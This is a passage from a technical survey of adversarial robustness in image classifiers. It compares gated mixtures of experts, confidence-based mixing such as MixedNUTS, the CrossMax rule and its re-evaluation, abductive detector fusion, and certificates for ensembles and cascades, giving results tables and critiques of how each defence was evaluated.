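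But the gate never sees the original picture, so it has to infer the perturbation from the altered one. The attacker can also succeed either by fooling the right specialist or by getting the input sent to the wrong specialist and fooling that one. The wrong specialist may take little extra perturbation to fool, because it wasn't trained against this type of change. Whether fooling the gate and fooling a specialist interfere with each other depends on the networks, as the earlier pairs of members showed. Measuring how much harder it is to do both requires attacking the gate and all the specialists at once.

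### Training the members and the gate together

Synergy-of-Experts trains its members together with their confidence estimates. Those estimates act as a hard gate, so the system needs no separate gating network.

AdvMoE, a 2023 method by Yihua Zhang and others, puts the experts inside one convolutional network. For each picture, routers choose which groups of filters to use, and adversarial training alternates between the routers and the experts. *Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary adversarial training made such networks, despite their larger capacity, behave much like networks without gates.

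*Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) combines nine ResNet-18 networks with a soft gate, a small network that takes the pixels as input and gives each of the nine a weight. The system's output is the weighted sum of their logits. One network first trains on clean pictures. Four train on pictures altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack, with a random budget between 0.01 and 0.09, and four on PGD pictures made with a random number of steps between 10 and 50. All nine networks and the gate then train together on clean, FGSM and PGD versions of each picture.

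They also retrained Synergy-of-Experts and AdvMoE for comparison. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The PGD test used a perturbation budget of 8/255, with 100 steps and three restarts.

| System | Clean | FGSM at 0.03 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undefended network | 92.35% | 40.97% | 37.07% |
| One network with PGD training | 87.99% | 41.46% | 58.05% |
| AdvMoE | 88.27% | 40.88% | 42.47% |
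| Synergy-of-Experts | 81.69% | 60.27% | 62.03% |
| Divided We Fall | 91.19% | 74.76% | 64.20% |

The attacks on Divided We Fall followed the gradient through the gate and all the experts, which is the right target. But Meymani and Razavi-Far used only FGSM and PGD, and the PGD results are not credible measures of robustness. FGSM's budget of 0.03 is smaller than PGD's 8/255, so PGD could have reached every picture that FGSM found. The PGD-trained network should therefore score no higher under PGD (last column) than its 41.46% under FGSM, yet it scores 58.05%. The undefended network's 37% is also implausibly high.

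These faults also inflate the scores of the competing systems, so the ranking may still be right. But the PGD attack missed at least 16.6 points' worth of adversarial examples on one network, and it may have missed as many or more on the gated system. The test that Meymani and Razavi-Far call adaptive adds little. It averages the gradient over a single random sample, and the system uses no randomness when classifying, so the test is just PGD with 100 steps.

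Their results on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, look similar, with 92.35% clean accuracy and 63.69% under the same PGD attack. AdvMoE's accuracy on SVHN fell from 42.68% after 50 attack steps to 8.33% after 100, so the attack was still far from its full effect when it seemed to have levelled off.

### Attacking the router and the experts separately

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gate or the experts are the weaker part of a mixture of experts. They trained four ResNet-18 experts on CIFAR-10 with a hard gate and no adversarial training. One attack aimed to change the experts' outputs, assuming that the gate's weights stayed fixed, and the other did the reverse. They then tested the images from each attack on the real system, where both parts could change. The table shows accuracy under these attacks at 8/255. Accuracy on clean images was 92.14%.

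| Target of the attack | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.11% | 2.95% |
| Router | 54.67% | 55.20% |
| Whole system | 52.54% | 14.25% |

They conclude that the experts are much more vulnerable than the router. The attack on the experts produced ordinary altered pictures within the budget, so the system's true robust accuracy is at most 2.95%, even though it scored higher against the attack on the whole system. Because a hard choice has no usable gradient, Zhang and colleagues tried replacing it with a smooth weighted average during the attack. Under PGD, this lowered the measured accuracy of the whole system only from 52.54% to 46.02%. An attack that goes through the router can therefore be weaker than one that ignores it, so testers need to run both.

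The router's score of about 55% does not show that it is hard to mislead. Changing the route causes an error only if the new expert is wrong, and these four experts all learned the same task. When Zhang and colleagues trained the system adversarially, the PGD attack on the router reduced accuracy only from 79.08% to 78.91%, as one would expect if the experts are nearly interchangeable. If the experts were specialists, the same change of route could do far more harm.

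They did see harm from changed routes during adversarial training. Accuracy dropped sharply partway through, which they attribute to the router sending attacked pictures to a different, weaker expert. Their remedy, robust training with experts' robustification (RT-ER), minimises

L(F(x + δ), y) + β · KL(f₂(x + δ), f₂(x))

where f₂ is the expert with the second-largest weight on the attacked picture, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The added term keeps the runner-up's output stable, so that switching to it does less damage. Under PGD, RT-ER scored 69.09% and ordinary adversarial training of the same system 53.74%. With the smoothed gate, the scores were 68.96% and 51.03%.

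After this training, attacking the router did more damage than attacking the experts. Under PGD, accuracy was 72.28% when the router was attacked and 75.71% when the experts were. AutoAttack gave the same order, with 54.84% and 57.86%. The finding that experts are the weak part therefore applies to a system trained without attacks, but not to one whose experts are already robust.

### Mixing a robust system with an accurate one

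RT-ER lowers clean accuracy to 77.81%, so Zhang and colleagues also combine a standard mixture of experts F_S with a robust one F_R:

F_D(x) = (1 − α) · F_S(x) + α · F_R(x), with α between ½ and 1

Each half has its own gate, but the weight α between the halves is fixed. With α = 0.7, if the standard half assigns probability 1 to a wrong class, the robust half can outweigh it only by assigning the correct class a probability more than 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, higher than that of every other class. Joint training is meant to enlarge this margin.

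The next table gives CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255. The last column gives each model's lowest accuracy across the attacks on it. For a single mixture, these target the whole system, the experts and the router. For a dual model, they target the whole system and each half.

| System | Clean | Attack on whole system | Lowest of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mixture, TRADES | 83.81% | 38.90% | 38.90% |
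| One mixture, AdvMoE | 76.83% | 44.17% | 44.17% |
| One mixture, RT-ER | 75.92% | 54.36% | 54.36% |
| Dual model, halves trained separately | 89.81% | 33.64% | 14.34% |
| Dual model, halves trained jointly | 92.29% | 54.55% | 45.55% |

The joint dual model appears far more accurate than RT-ER on clean pictures and equally robust to an attack on the whole system. But an attack on its standard half alone reduces its accuracy to 45.55%, nine points below RT-ER. On Tiny ImageNet, with vision transformers as experts and a budget of 2/255, the joint model's accuracy is 52.91% under the attack on the whole system and 28.82% under the attack on its standard half. The lower figures are the ones to use as measures of its robustness, though it may still offer a good trade between clean and robust accuracy.

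AutoAttack also lowered RT-ER's score by almost 15 points compared with PGD. Zhang and colleagues report results with the smoothed gate only for PGD attacks on single mixtures, so running AutoAttack with that gate could lower these figures further. AdvMoE's results differ greatly between studies. In this study it had 76.83% clean accuracy and 58.67% under PGD, while Meymani and Razavi-Far's version had 88.27% clean accuracy and about 44% under PGD with the same number of steps.

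Zhang and colleagues also derive a distance within which an attacker cannot change a single mixture's decision. Their formula divides the correct class's lead by a limit on how fast that class's score can fall, but it doesn't account for the fact that another class's score can rise at the same time. With scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the formula allows the correct class's score to fall by 0.2, although a fall of just over 0.1 changes the decision if the other score rises by the same amount. Their formula for the dual model includes both changes, and with α = 1 it gives about half the distance.

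### Routing by disagreement

A gate can also use the members' disagreement as a sign that a picture needs different treatment. Jung and Lau (2026), in *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners*, measure it with

J(x) = H(p̄(x)) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ(x))

where pₖ(x) is member k's set of probabilities, p̄(x) is their average, and H is entropy. J is 0 if all K members give the same probabilities and grows as they favour different classes.

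The first layer of their system has 16 networks, eight trained on clean pictures and eight adapted to weakly perturbed ones. If J is below a threshold, the system averages the outputs of these networks. Otherwise it passes the picture to four specialists trained on perturbed pictures that the first layer had rejected. On a mixture of clean and perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures, the system scored 86.83%, compared with 78.44% for averaging the probabilities of all the networks without a gate.

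This comparison tests gating directly against averaging, and the gain of 8.4 points is large. But the perturbed pictures were made to fool the average of the eight original networks, not the gated system. Jung and Lau also chose the threshold using validation pictures from the same kind of mixture. In their separate attack tests, the attacks followed the gradient of whichever layer handled the original picture and did not adjust if the route changed. They claim only to approximate an attacker who can send queries but cannot see the members or the routing rule. Their results are therefore evidence about a black-box setting and do not reliably show how the system would perform against an attacker who knows the gate.

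The networks can also agree on wrong answers. On pictures made with a stronger attack at an ℓ₂ budget of 0.7, the eight original networks agreed closely enough for the system to accept 66% of them, but it labelled only 18% of the accepted pictures correctly. With all 16 networks, the system accepted 22% and labelled half of those correctly. The added networks made disagreement a more reliable warning, but an attacker who targeted all 16 could try to make them agree on a wrong answer.

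*Dynamic ensemble selection based on Deep Neural Network Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) also reports results that favour selection under black-box attack. Using the single network with the lowest estimated uncertainty worked best, and combining more networks reduced robustness under strong attack. As with Jung and Lau's results, the experiments did not include an attacker who manipulates the estimate used to make the choice.

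### How much does the gate itself contribute?

The cleanest test of a gate is to replace it with equal weights and keep the trained members. Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner (2024) did this in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*, using two networks that label every pixel of a traffic scene, one trained on city streets and the other on highways. The table gives results for one pair of networks, with scores from 0 to 100 that measure how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, and the gate gave each network a separate weight for each class.

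| System | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained on both kinds of road | 39.44 | 8.27 | 1.04 |
| Average of the two specialists | 34.23 | 7.36 | 1.28 |
| Gate over the two specialists | 44.35 | 9.38 | 1.32 |

On clean images, the gate added ten points to the average because it could tell a city street from a highway. Under PGD, it added 0.04. A version with an extra trained layer after the gate reached 2.78, which is still close to zero and may partly reflect the extra layer rather than the gating. Results were similar for a second pair of networks, with every combination below 1 under PGD. Neither specialist network had any adversarial training, so the gate had no robust network to choose.

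Adversarial training can make the experts more robust, but the gate may still choose poorly among them. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska and others replaced blocks inside ResNets with small groups of experts and tested the networks on CIFAR-100. Without adversarial training, the experts added little or no robustness. In the adversarially trained networks, the researchers also switched off the gate and sent every picture through one fixed expert. Under twenty-step PGD, three of the five gated networks contained experts that were more robust alone than the full network. The best of these fixed paths scored about 25%, up to 7.5 points above an ordinary network.

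This happened when training used switch loss, a penalty meant to spread pictures evenly over the experts. Most pictures still went to a few experts, which may have become more robust because they received most of the adversarial training. Here the gate reduced robustness compared with the best fixed choice. A different penalty, based on entropy, spread the pictures more evenly.

Extra networks can also help without a gate. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) adversarially trained four networks as one ensemble, which had 49.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 43.9% for its best member alone. This 5.8-point gain is close to the 6.2-point gain of *Divided We Fall* over a single network with PGD training. The studies used different attacks and baselines, so the similarity proves little, but the 2018 result shows that a gain of this size does not require a gate.

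The cause of RT-ER's gain is clearer. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ordinary adversarial training using the same gate and the same number of experts, so the 15-point improvement under PGD comes from the training loss. Going from three experts to five raised robust accuracy by only one point. They did not test a single network with a similar penalty, or an average of the four robust experts, so the gate's contribution remains unknown.

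It is also unknown how much the gate contributes in Synergy-of-Experts and Divided We Fall. In Meymani and Razavi-Far's tests, Synergy-of-Experts beat the single network by four points under PGD, but nobody averaged its members for comparison. Divided We Fall runs nine networks on every picture and has three stages of adversarial training (the FGSM experts, the PGD experts and the joint training), all of which could contribute to its robustness. The paper leaves ablations, which remove one component at a time, to future work because full training took about 240 GPU-hours.

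The most useful ablation would need no retraining. A tester could set the gate's weights for the nine trained networks to 1/9 each and run a new attack against the average. A second test could use only the most robust network, chosen on separate images. Running AutoAttack, along with attacks on the gate, the individual networks and the whole system, would then show what the learned weights add.

Averaging might do badly in that test only because the networks had adapted to the gate during joint training. A fairer comparison would take more computation. It would train a second set of nine networks with their outputs averaged equally from the start, on the same pictures and for the same time. Training a single larger network in the same way would show how much of any gain comes from size. If the gated system still did better than both when each system faced the strongest attack against it,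 the difference could reasonably be attributed to gating.

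## Can the members' confidence or consistency show which one to trust?

A system needs no separate gate if the members' own outputs show which member is right. Confidence is the obvious signal, and averaging already uses it. But an attacker can make an undefended network almost certain of a wrong class, so the designer of a confidence-based rule has to choose carefully which members' confidence it uses.

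### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

Adversarially trained networks usually label fewer clean pictures correctly than ordinary networks do. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, tried to recover the lost accuracy by mixing the probabilities of two networks, with the same formula as the dual mixture of experts described earlier:

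F(x) = (1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x), with α between ½ and 1

Here g is a standard network trained only for clean accuracy, and h is a robust one. In an earlier version of the method, h was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each picture with the training pictures. Bai and colleagues replaced it because such classifiers label only about 35% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

The margin of h is the probability of its top class minus that of the runner-up. As in the dual model, the mixture is right whenever h is right with a margin above (1 − α)/α, whatever an attacker does to g. If α were below ½, this threshold would exceed 1 and no margin would be large enough.

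The table below shows three versions of a cat photograph with α = 0.75, which gives a threshold of 0.33. The standard network assigns all its probability to one class.

| Picture | Standard network | Robust network: cat, dog, frog | Mixture: cat, dog | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | cat | 0.35, 0.45, 0.20 | 0.51, 0.34 | cat |
| Attacked, wide margin | dog | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.53, 0.40 | cat |
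| Attacked, narrow margin | dog | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.38, 0.55 | dog |

In the first row, the standard network corrects a mistake that the robust network made with low confidence. In the second, the robust network is confident enough to outweigh the standard network's error. In the third, the mixture is wrong, although the robust network alone would have been right. Mixing therefore helps only if the robust network tends to have low confidence when it is wrong and high confidence when it is right, even under attack.

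Robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *MixedNUTS* that a varied set of published robust models had higher margins on correct answers than on wrong ones, for both clean and attacked pictures. Under attack, however, standard networks often have margins close to 1 for the wrong class, and these can be higher than their margins on clean pictures they get right.

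Adaptive smoothing also includes a small mixing network, a learned gate that adjusts α for each picture. Bai and colleagues adapted it from a detector of adversarial pictures and trained it on strong attacks, including an adaptive version of AutoAttack. They acknowledge that such detectors work against the kinds of attack they were trained on, but not necessarily against others. On CIFAR-100, the system reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

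### How MixedNUTS reshapes confidence

MixedNUTS changes the two networks' outputs so that the robust network's margin separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly. It does this without the mixing network or any training.

The system replaces the standard network's probabilities with 1 for its top class and 0 for every other class. This discards the standard network's confidence, which an attacker can control, and ensures that the system always returns the answer of one of its two members. When they disagree, the system returns the robust network's class if the robust network gives that class a probability more than (1 − α)/α higher than it gives the standard network's class. Otherwise, it returns the standard network's class.

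For the robust network, it transforms the logits before the softmax:

1. Shift and scale the logits for each picture so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
2. Add a constant c, which is negative in practice, and apply GELU, a smooth function that moves most negative values close to 0 and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Call the result u.
3. Replace u with s · sign(u) · |u|^p, where s and p are positive constants.

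On CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues used c = −2.14, p = 3.57, s = 0.612 and α = 0.986, which gives a threshold of 0.014. The next table shows the effect of these settings when the top class has a standardised logit of 3 or 4 and none of the other 99 classes is above 2.

| Top class, standardised logit | Transformed logit | Probability of top class | Probability of each other class | Answer used if the networks disagree |
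|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.60 | 0.004 | robust network's |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.012 | 0.010 | standard network's |

The transformation turns a moderate difference in logits into a very large difference in margin. Under these assumptions, the answer switches at a standardised logit of about 3.4.

To choose the constants, they tried 512 combinations of s, p and c on attacked and clean pictures. For each, they set α so that 98.5% (99% for ImageNet) of the attacked pictures that the robust network classified correctly kept a margin above the threshold. They then chose the combination that left the fewest of the robust network's mistakes on clean pictures above the threshold, since the standard network can correct only the mistakes below it.

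This search used attacks made before the transformation. When the attacks targeted the transformed CIFAR-100 network instead, the share of clean mistakes above the threshold rose from 50.0% to 66.7% for the same retained robustness. Right and wrong answers are therefore less well separated when the attack targets the transformed margin.

### A gain in clean accuracy

The next table compares MixedNUTS with its members. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack. The budget for both CIFAR datasets is 8/255, and the MixedNUTS figures come from a version of AutoAttack adapted to the system.

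| Dataset | Standard network | Robust network | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50%, 0.00% | 93.27%, 71.07% | 95.19%, 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38%, 0.00% | 75.22%, 42.67% | 83.08%, 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18%, 0.00% | 78.92%, 59.56% | 81.48%, 58.50% |

Only clean accuracy improves, and robust accuracy falls slightly on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rises by 7.86 points and robust accuracy falls by 0.87. The settings imply a loss close to this, since 98.5% of 42.67% is 42.03%. With the same two CIFAR-100 networks, adaptive smoothing gained 9.99 points of clean accuracy and lost 3.95 points of robust accuracy.

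The logit transformation accounts for much of the improvement over plain mixing. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, mixing without it gave 77.6% clean and 39.9% robust accuracy, compared with 82.8% and 41.6% for MixedNUTS. Discarding the standard network's confidence mattered less, since keeping its usual probabilities lowered robust accuracy only to 41.3% at the same clean accuracy.

MixedNUTS runs two large networks, so part of its advantage might come from size. Bai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a larger TRADES network to match the size of a smaller version of MixedNUTS. The larger network did no better than the original TRADES network. But they kept the original training settings, which may not suit the larger network.

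Testing the system properly required an adapted attack, because replacing probabilities with 0 and 1 removes the standard network's gradient, and the flat part of GELU can weaken the robust network's. The attack followed the gradient of a smoother substitute, which kept the standard network's ordinary probabilities and mostly used the robust network's untransformed ones. It then tested the resulting pictures on the real system.

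Using the shortcut around the logit transformation lowered measured accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42.97% to 41.80%. Without it, the black-box part of AutoAttack found 12 adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed, but with it, the black-box part found no more. The results with the shortcut are therefore more credible than those from a standard AutoAttack run, although they are still upper bounds.

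Confidence is a useful guide only if an attacker cannot easily raise it for a wrong class. In MixedNUTS, the robust network's adversarial training provides that protection. The standard network lacks it, so the two could not swap roles. If the system returned the standard network's answer whenever that network was confident, an attacker could defeat the system on nearly every picture.

### CrossMax: limiting the influence of one confident member

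Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, designed a rule called CrossMax to stop one member from dominating an average. They point out that an attacker can concentrate on a single member and raise its logit for a wrong class until the average changes, as member C did in the first cat photograph. CrossMax works as follows:

1. From each member's logits, subtract that member's highest logit. Its top class now scores 0 and the others score below 0.
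2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any member gives it. Every class now has a best score of 0.
3. For each class, take the median score, or the k-th highest if the members differ in quality. Choose the class with the highest result.

The third step is based on Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid and so cannot set the price alone. For the first cat photograph, the logits for cat, dog and frog were 3, 0, 0 for member A; 2, 0, 1 for B; and 0, 9, 0 for C. Applied to these logits, the rule gives the following scores.

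| | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after step 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| B after step 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| C after step 1 | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| A after step 2 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| B after step 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| C after step 2 | −9 | 0 | −8 |
| Median | 0 | −2 | −2 |

CrossMax chooses cat, while averaging the logits chose dog. Raising C's logit for dog from 9 to 90 would not change the medians.

If all the members had identical logits, the second step would turn every score into 0, so the classes would tie however certain the members were. The final scores therefore depend on the differences between members as well as on how far the top class leads, which may make their gradient a poor guide for an attack.

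In the main system, the members are parts of one network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built what they call a self-ensemble by attaching a simple linear classifier to each of the network's inner layers and combining these classifiers with CrossMax, taking the third-highest score. Most inner layers still classified pictures correctly when the pictures were made to fool the last layer, and attacks on early, middle or late layers mostly affected only nearby layers. As with transfer between separate networks, this shows that attacks on one member may miss the others, but not that a joint attack would fail.

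The system also gives the network four copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts, and changes in contrast and colour. Without adversarial training, a combination of three self-ensembles scored 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. The best leaderboard models at the time scored 73.71% and 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised the combination's scores to 78.13% and 51.28%.

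The original results gave reasons for caution. The paper lists accuracies of 68.75% and 37.32% for the second of the two attacks, alongside the headline scores for the system without adversarial training. The higher scores may come from running the attacked pictures through the randomised system again.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also combined ten ordinary ResNet-18 networks, using the median with and without CrossMax's two normalisation steps. At a budget of 4/255, the median alone kept 4% accuracy. Adding only the first step also gave 4%, and adding only the second gave 0%. Adding both gave 22% in the right order and 0% in the reverse order. Fort and Lakshminarayanan made a similar comparison on the main system and took it as a sign that CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients, but a rule that masks gradients could produce the same jump in accuracy.

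### The re-evaluation of CrossMax

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the rule did mask gradients. To check whether the original attack was strong enough, they first retrained the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation code. The code passed this test only 60% of the time.

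They then replaced CrossMax with a plain mean of the layers' logits, which lowered the measured accuracy. CrossMax might have been supplying the robustness, or it might have been preventing the attack from finding adversarial examples. To find out, they made adversarial pictures by attacking the version with the mean and tested them on the original system with CrossMax. These pictures fooled it much more often than pictures made by attacking it directly, so the direct attack had been missing adversarial examples that existed.

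The table gives the accuracy of a single self-ensemble on 100 images from each dataset at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues trained the self-ensemble with the official code.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the plain-mean version, transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging the gradient over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
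| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second adaptive one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The transferred attack needed no new technique. Averaging has a smooth gradient, which makes it easy to attack and also makes it a useful substitute when the real rule lacks one. With a usable gradient, the attack could find small changes that misled enough layers of the undefended network at once. Zhang and colleagues did not test the combination of three self-ensembles or the adversarially trained version, because the models and their training code were not public. The headline scores of 72% and 78% have therefore not been independently checked.

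The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy close to zero, but it had its own error. Its attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the changes could reach 160/255. The original team acknowledged the mistake, and the corrected version added a second team's attack. The table gives the corrected results. To prevent such errors, Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked pictures and check them with a separate program.

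Fort also attacked a stronger version that used all 54 layers of the network, with perturbations limited to 8/255. He reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. This is higher than the 13.6% for the released version but less than half the accuracy originally claimed. The tests of the two versions used different models and attacks.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks on this system should not count as failures, because the altered pictures mislead people too. At a lecture, he showed an altered picture of a house, which the system labelled as a road, and one of the sea, which it labelled as a mountain. Given a short list of possible classes, the audience mostly chose the system's label. Two pictures and a short list of answers are weak evidence about the rest of the failures. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the changes in their own adversarial examples resembled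 the wrong class and others did not.

### Choosing detections by logical consistency

A system can also look for contradictions between its members. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines six object detectors for aerial pictures, each trained for different weather. Abduction here means accepting as many detections as possible while keeping contradictions few. A contradiction occurs when one object has two labels.

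The first stage checks each detector separately for errors. A detector turns every object into a list of 1,024 numbers, its embedding, before choosing a label. For each class, the system stores three typical embeddings from the training data. A small classifier then uses a new embedding's distances from all the stored ones to estimate the probability that the label is wrong. On the test pictures, this check found only about 19% of the errors, although 74% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

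In the second stage, the system chooses whether to accept each detector's labels for each class. For example, if the fog detector's "vehicle" labels cause too many contradictions, the system can reject them and keep that detector's "pedestrian" labels. The exact method makes these choices by solving an integer program, an optimisation with yes-or-no variables, and a faster method makes them one at a time. If an object still has several labels, the system uses the one from the most confident detector.

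Leiva and colleagues compared these methods with plurality voting on 15 sets of simulated pictures. The table gives the average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported labels that are right with the share of objects found and labelled correctly. The attack rate is the probability that the attacker interferes with an object.

| Method | No attack | Rate 0.4 | Rate 0.9 |
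|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Plurality vote, no label if tied | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Plurality vote, ties broken by confidence | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Abduction, fast method | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Abduction, exact method | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Without an attack, plurality voting scored slightly higher than the exact method, at 0.636 against 0.632. At the highest attack rate, the exact method beat voting by 0.07 and the fast method beat it by 0.02. In a smaller test with one ordinary and one infrared detector, voting and abduction both scored 0.672 on clean data, slightly below the 0.680 of the infrared detector alone. When the attacker changed one detector's label on 90% of the objects, voting scored 0.376 and the two abduction methods scored 0.395 and 0.410.

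In the main experiment, the attacker chose three of the six detectors at random for each attacked object and replaced their labels with the same wrong class. It did not alter any pictures in this or the other tests. The attack imitates someone who has gained control of several detectors' outputs and wants to defeat a vote. It is not an adaptive attack on abduction, because the attacker did not try to avoid the error check or the contradictions. An attacker who made all six detectors agree on a wrong label would create no contradiction.

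Replacing labels also makes the error check's task easier. The label becomes "pedestrian" but the embedding is still that of a vehicle, which is the kind of mismatch the check is meant to detect. An attacker who alters the picture to change the label must also change the embedding, because the detector computes the label from it. This would probably move the embedding towards the stored examples of the wrong class, where the check is less likely to flag it. The attack could also raise the confidence used to break ties. Measuring how well abduction protects against altered pictures would require an attack designed to produce all of these effects at once, within a fixed perturbation budget.

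## Which combination rules can carry a certificate?

The measured accuracy of CrossMax fell sharply as the attacks improved. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no picture in the perturbation set changes the decision, so it doesn't depend on any attack. A certifier typically computes limits on each class's score over the set. If the score for cat can't fall below 2.1 and no other score can rise above 1.8, the network classifies every picture in the set as a cat.

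A certifier is sound if it never issues a false certificate. A sound certifier may still fail to certify a robust image, because bounds that are quick to compute are often too loose. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a system labels correctly and certifies. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

Certifying the members is not enough to certify their combination. Suppose members A and B both have certificates for cat, member C has none, and the system averages logits. An attacker who raises C's logit for dog to 9, as in the first cat photograph, can give dog the highest average logit even though both certificates still hold. Each combination rule therefore needs its own condition for certifying the combined prediction.

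### Joint conditions for unanimity, majority and averaging

Jonas and Evans define what an attacker must be unable to do under three rules, and give a way to check each one.

| Rule | What no allowed picture may do | Simple check |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity with abstention | make all members choose the same wrong class | at least one member is certified |
| Majority with abstention | make more than half choose the same wrong class | more than half are certified |
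| Averaging | give a wrong class the highest average | certify the average as one large network |

The first two conditions count an abstention as a success, so an attacker may still be able to stop the system from labelling a certified picture.

A certificate for the average also proves that unanimity is robust. If the average score for cat is above that for dog on every allowed picture, then on each picture at least one member scores cat above dog, so the members can't all choose dog. That member may differ from picture to picture, so the average can be certified even when no single member is robust on the whole perturbation set.

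Jonas and Evans trained small MNIST networks, each to defend only certain digits, and certified them at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The table shows the best ensemble of each size. The last two columns give results on unaltered images.

| System | Certified | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network for all digits | 72.7% | 5.0% | none |
| Two members, unanimity | 77.3% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Two members, averaging | 78.1% | 3.0% | none |
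| Five members, unanimity | 84.1% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| Five members, averaging | 85.3% | 1.7% | none |
| Ten members, unanimity | 85.4% | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Ten members, averaging | 85.6% | 1.5% | none |

Requiring all ten members to agree almost eliminated wrong answers, but the system correctly labelled only about 90% of unaltered digits, compared with 95% for the single network. Averaging certified slightly more digits without abstaining.

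Counting certified members was almost useless for a majority vote of five. Each member defended only two of the ten digits, so usually only one was robust on a given picture, which is enough to certify a unanimity rule but not a majority vote.

However, the single network was a weak baseline. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists single MNIST networks with about 95% certified accuracy at the same budget, ten points above the best ensemble here. The gain therefore shows that specialists can make up for one another's weaknesses, but not that combining them beats a well-trained network.

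An average can also be certified from lower limits on its members' leads. If the correct class's lead over another class is always at least Mᵢ in member i, its lead in a weighted average is always at least Σ wᵢMᵢ. With equal weights and limits of 2.0 and −0.5, the average keeps a lead of at least 0.75, although the second member has no certificate. Multiplying a network's outputs by a constant changes its limits but not its robustness, so *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) rescales the limits before choosing the weights. According to the paper, equal weights cannot guarantee the best margins when there are few networks to choose from.

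### Why a cascade's certificate can be false

A cascade runs its members in a fixed order and returns the first label that a member certifies. If none does, it returns the last member's label. The cascade reports its output as certified whenever a member certifies its label, which seems safe because that member's label cannot change within the budget.

Mangal and colleagues proved that this claim can be false even if every member's certifier is sound. For example, suppose a cat photograph has a feature s equal to 0, which an attacker can change by up to 1. Member 1 answers cat if s is below −0.5 and dog otherwise. Member 2 uses the same rule with a boundary of 1.2. Each member certifies its answer when s is more than 1 from its boundary.

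| Picture | Member 1 | Member 2 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, s = 0 | dog, uncertified | cat, certified | cat, certified |
| Altered, s = 0.8 | dog, certified | cat, uncertified | dog, certified |

Both members' certificates are true. Member 2 answers cat everywhere within 1 of the original, and member 1 answers dog everywhere within 1 of the altered picture. But neither certificate covers the choice of member, which changes between the two pictures. The attacker has defeated the cascade the same way an attacker defeats a hard gate, by changing which member is used.

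Mangal and colleagues turned the proof into an attack. It searches for a nearby picture on which a member with a different label becomes certified and all earlier members lose their certificates. Because the cascade returns the last member's label even without a certificate, the attack also tries to remove the earlier members' certificates and make the last member mislabel the picture. They ran the attack on cascades that Wong and colleagues published in 2018. The table gives some of the ℓ∞ results.

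| Dataset and budget | Best single member, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 56.21% | 65.41% | 7.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |

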